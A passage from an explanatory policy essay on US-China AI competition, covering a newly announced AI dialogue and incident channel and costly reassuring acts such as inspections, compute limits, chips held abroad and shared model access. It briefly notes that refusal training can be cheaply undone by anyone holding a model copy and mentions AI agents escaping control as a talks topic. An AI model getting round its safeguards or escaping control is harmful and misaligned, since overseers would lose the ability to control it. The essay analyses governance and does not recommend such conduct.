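American readings of Chinese restraint have been just as divided. Analysts who follow Chinese companies, at Brookings and elsewhere, have largely accepted that Beijing cares more about putting AI to use than about reaching superintelligence first. Trump assumed in his remark that China would rush ahead if America paused. Amodei assumes much the same, but he worries about what a Chinese government would do with a lead, whether or not it is racing for one now, and wrote that such a lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. China's statements do little to settle this, because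 a government that was racing would also deny it. China's free release of many of its models is somewhat better evidence, since a state planning a surprise would keep its best models secret. But those releases are not evidence about the models that Chinese laboratories have not released.

The governments did better than the commentators. After the summit the White House announced a channel for the two countries to warn each other about serious AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, pointed out that the announcement didn't specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to disclose. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global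 governance* quotes Guo welcoming the talks, although he called them an "artificial intelligence" dialogue and said that the United Nations should have the central role. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, suggested that the talks might cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik on 11 November, Bessent said that the work had begun with setting up the dialogue. He said that the two governments were still establishing the incident channel and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik did not report any session. Joining a dialogue reveals little about a government's intentions because a hostile government would join as readily as a benign one. However, talks can lead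 to commitments that a hostile government would be less willing to make, such as inspections, whose terms have to be negotiated.

### Acts that rivals might believe, and what they cost

| Act | What it would show a rival | What it would cost the leader | How a hostile leader might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | What known data centres are doing | Exposure of commercial and military secrets | Train the real model somewhere else |
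| Limits on compute | That the leader has accepted a slower pace | Revenue, and perhaps the lead itself | Get more from the same chips |
| Chips held abroad | That the leader has something to lose by breaking its word | Control over valuable equipment | Seize the chips, or build replacements |
| Shared access to models | What the leader can do, with some of the benefits | Part of its commercial advantage | Share a weaker model |

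Patell and Guest explain that inspectors would have to establish both that the AI systems they had seen could not or would not help to dominate other countries, and that no other powerful systems existed. The first is hard because anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, so a single visit proves little about what the model will do next month. The second might require counting large stocks of chips throughout the United States to rule out secret data centres. The companies that run the data centres would also fear that whatever inspectors learned would help Chinese competitors.

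A limit on compute is easier to explain and in some ways easier to check, because chips and power lines are physical. It would also hold the leader back the most if it worked. Engineers have proposed hardware devices that would stop an AI system from acquiring particular dangerous abilities without affecting its other abilities, but the designers think these may take several more years to develop. Even with such devices, a system with no obvious military skills could still help scientists invent weapons.

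One of Patell and Guest's ideas is to put chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American companies could still use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. This avoids a problem with money held in escrow, which the leader could wait to get back before breaking its promise. Choosing a host would be difficult, because a friendly government might not dare to touch the chips and a neutral one might be tempted to take them for other reasons. If the United States turned aggressive, it would have to target the host as well as its rival, which makes aggression harder but not impossible. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such a loss of sovereignty today.

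An AI leader could take easier steps at home. Congress could insist on approving any first strike with AI-derived weapons, and the Pentagon could keep such weapons out of its most secretive category of programme, which it reports to only a handful of legislators. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. A foreign government could read these rules, but it couldn't be sure that officials were following them. Publishing special procedures for AI weapons would also give rivals a reason to think that the government expects to have some soon.

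Shared access would suit a leader that wanted its rivals to gain from its success, but it is the hardest option to combine with current American policy. A government can't easily reassure rivals by offering access to its best AI while restricting the chips that run it, and Chinese developers could train their own systems on the American models' output. Handing over the models themselves would go further and be almost impossible to reverse.

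Patell and Guest note that a rival which expects to catch up needs to feel safe only until it does, so the reassurance may not have to last for ever. This makes the leader's problem more like Kydd's, in which small gestures come before large ones, and the incident channel would be a natural place to begin. A government that used it to report an embarrassing accident in one of its laboratories before the press found out would be disclosing something that a state intent on concealment would rather keep secret.
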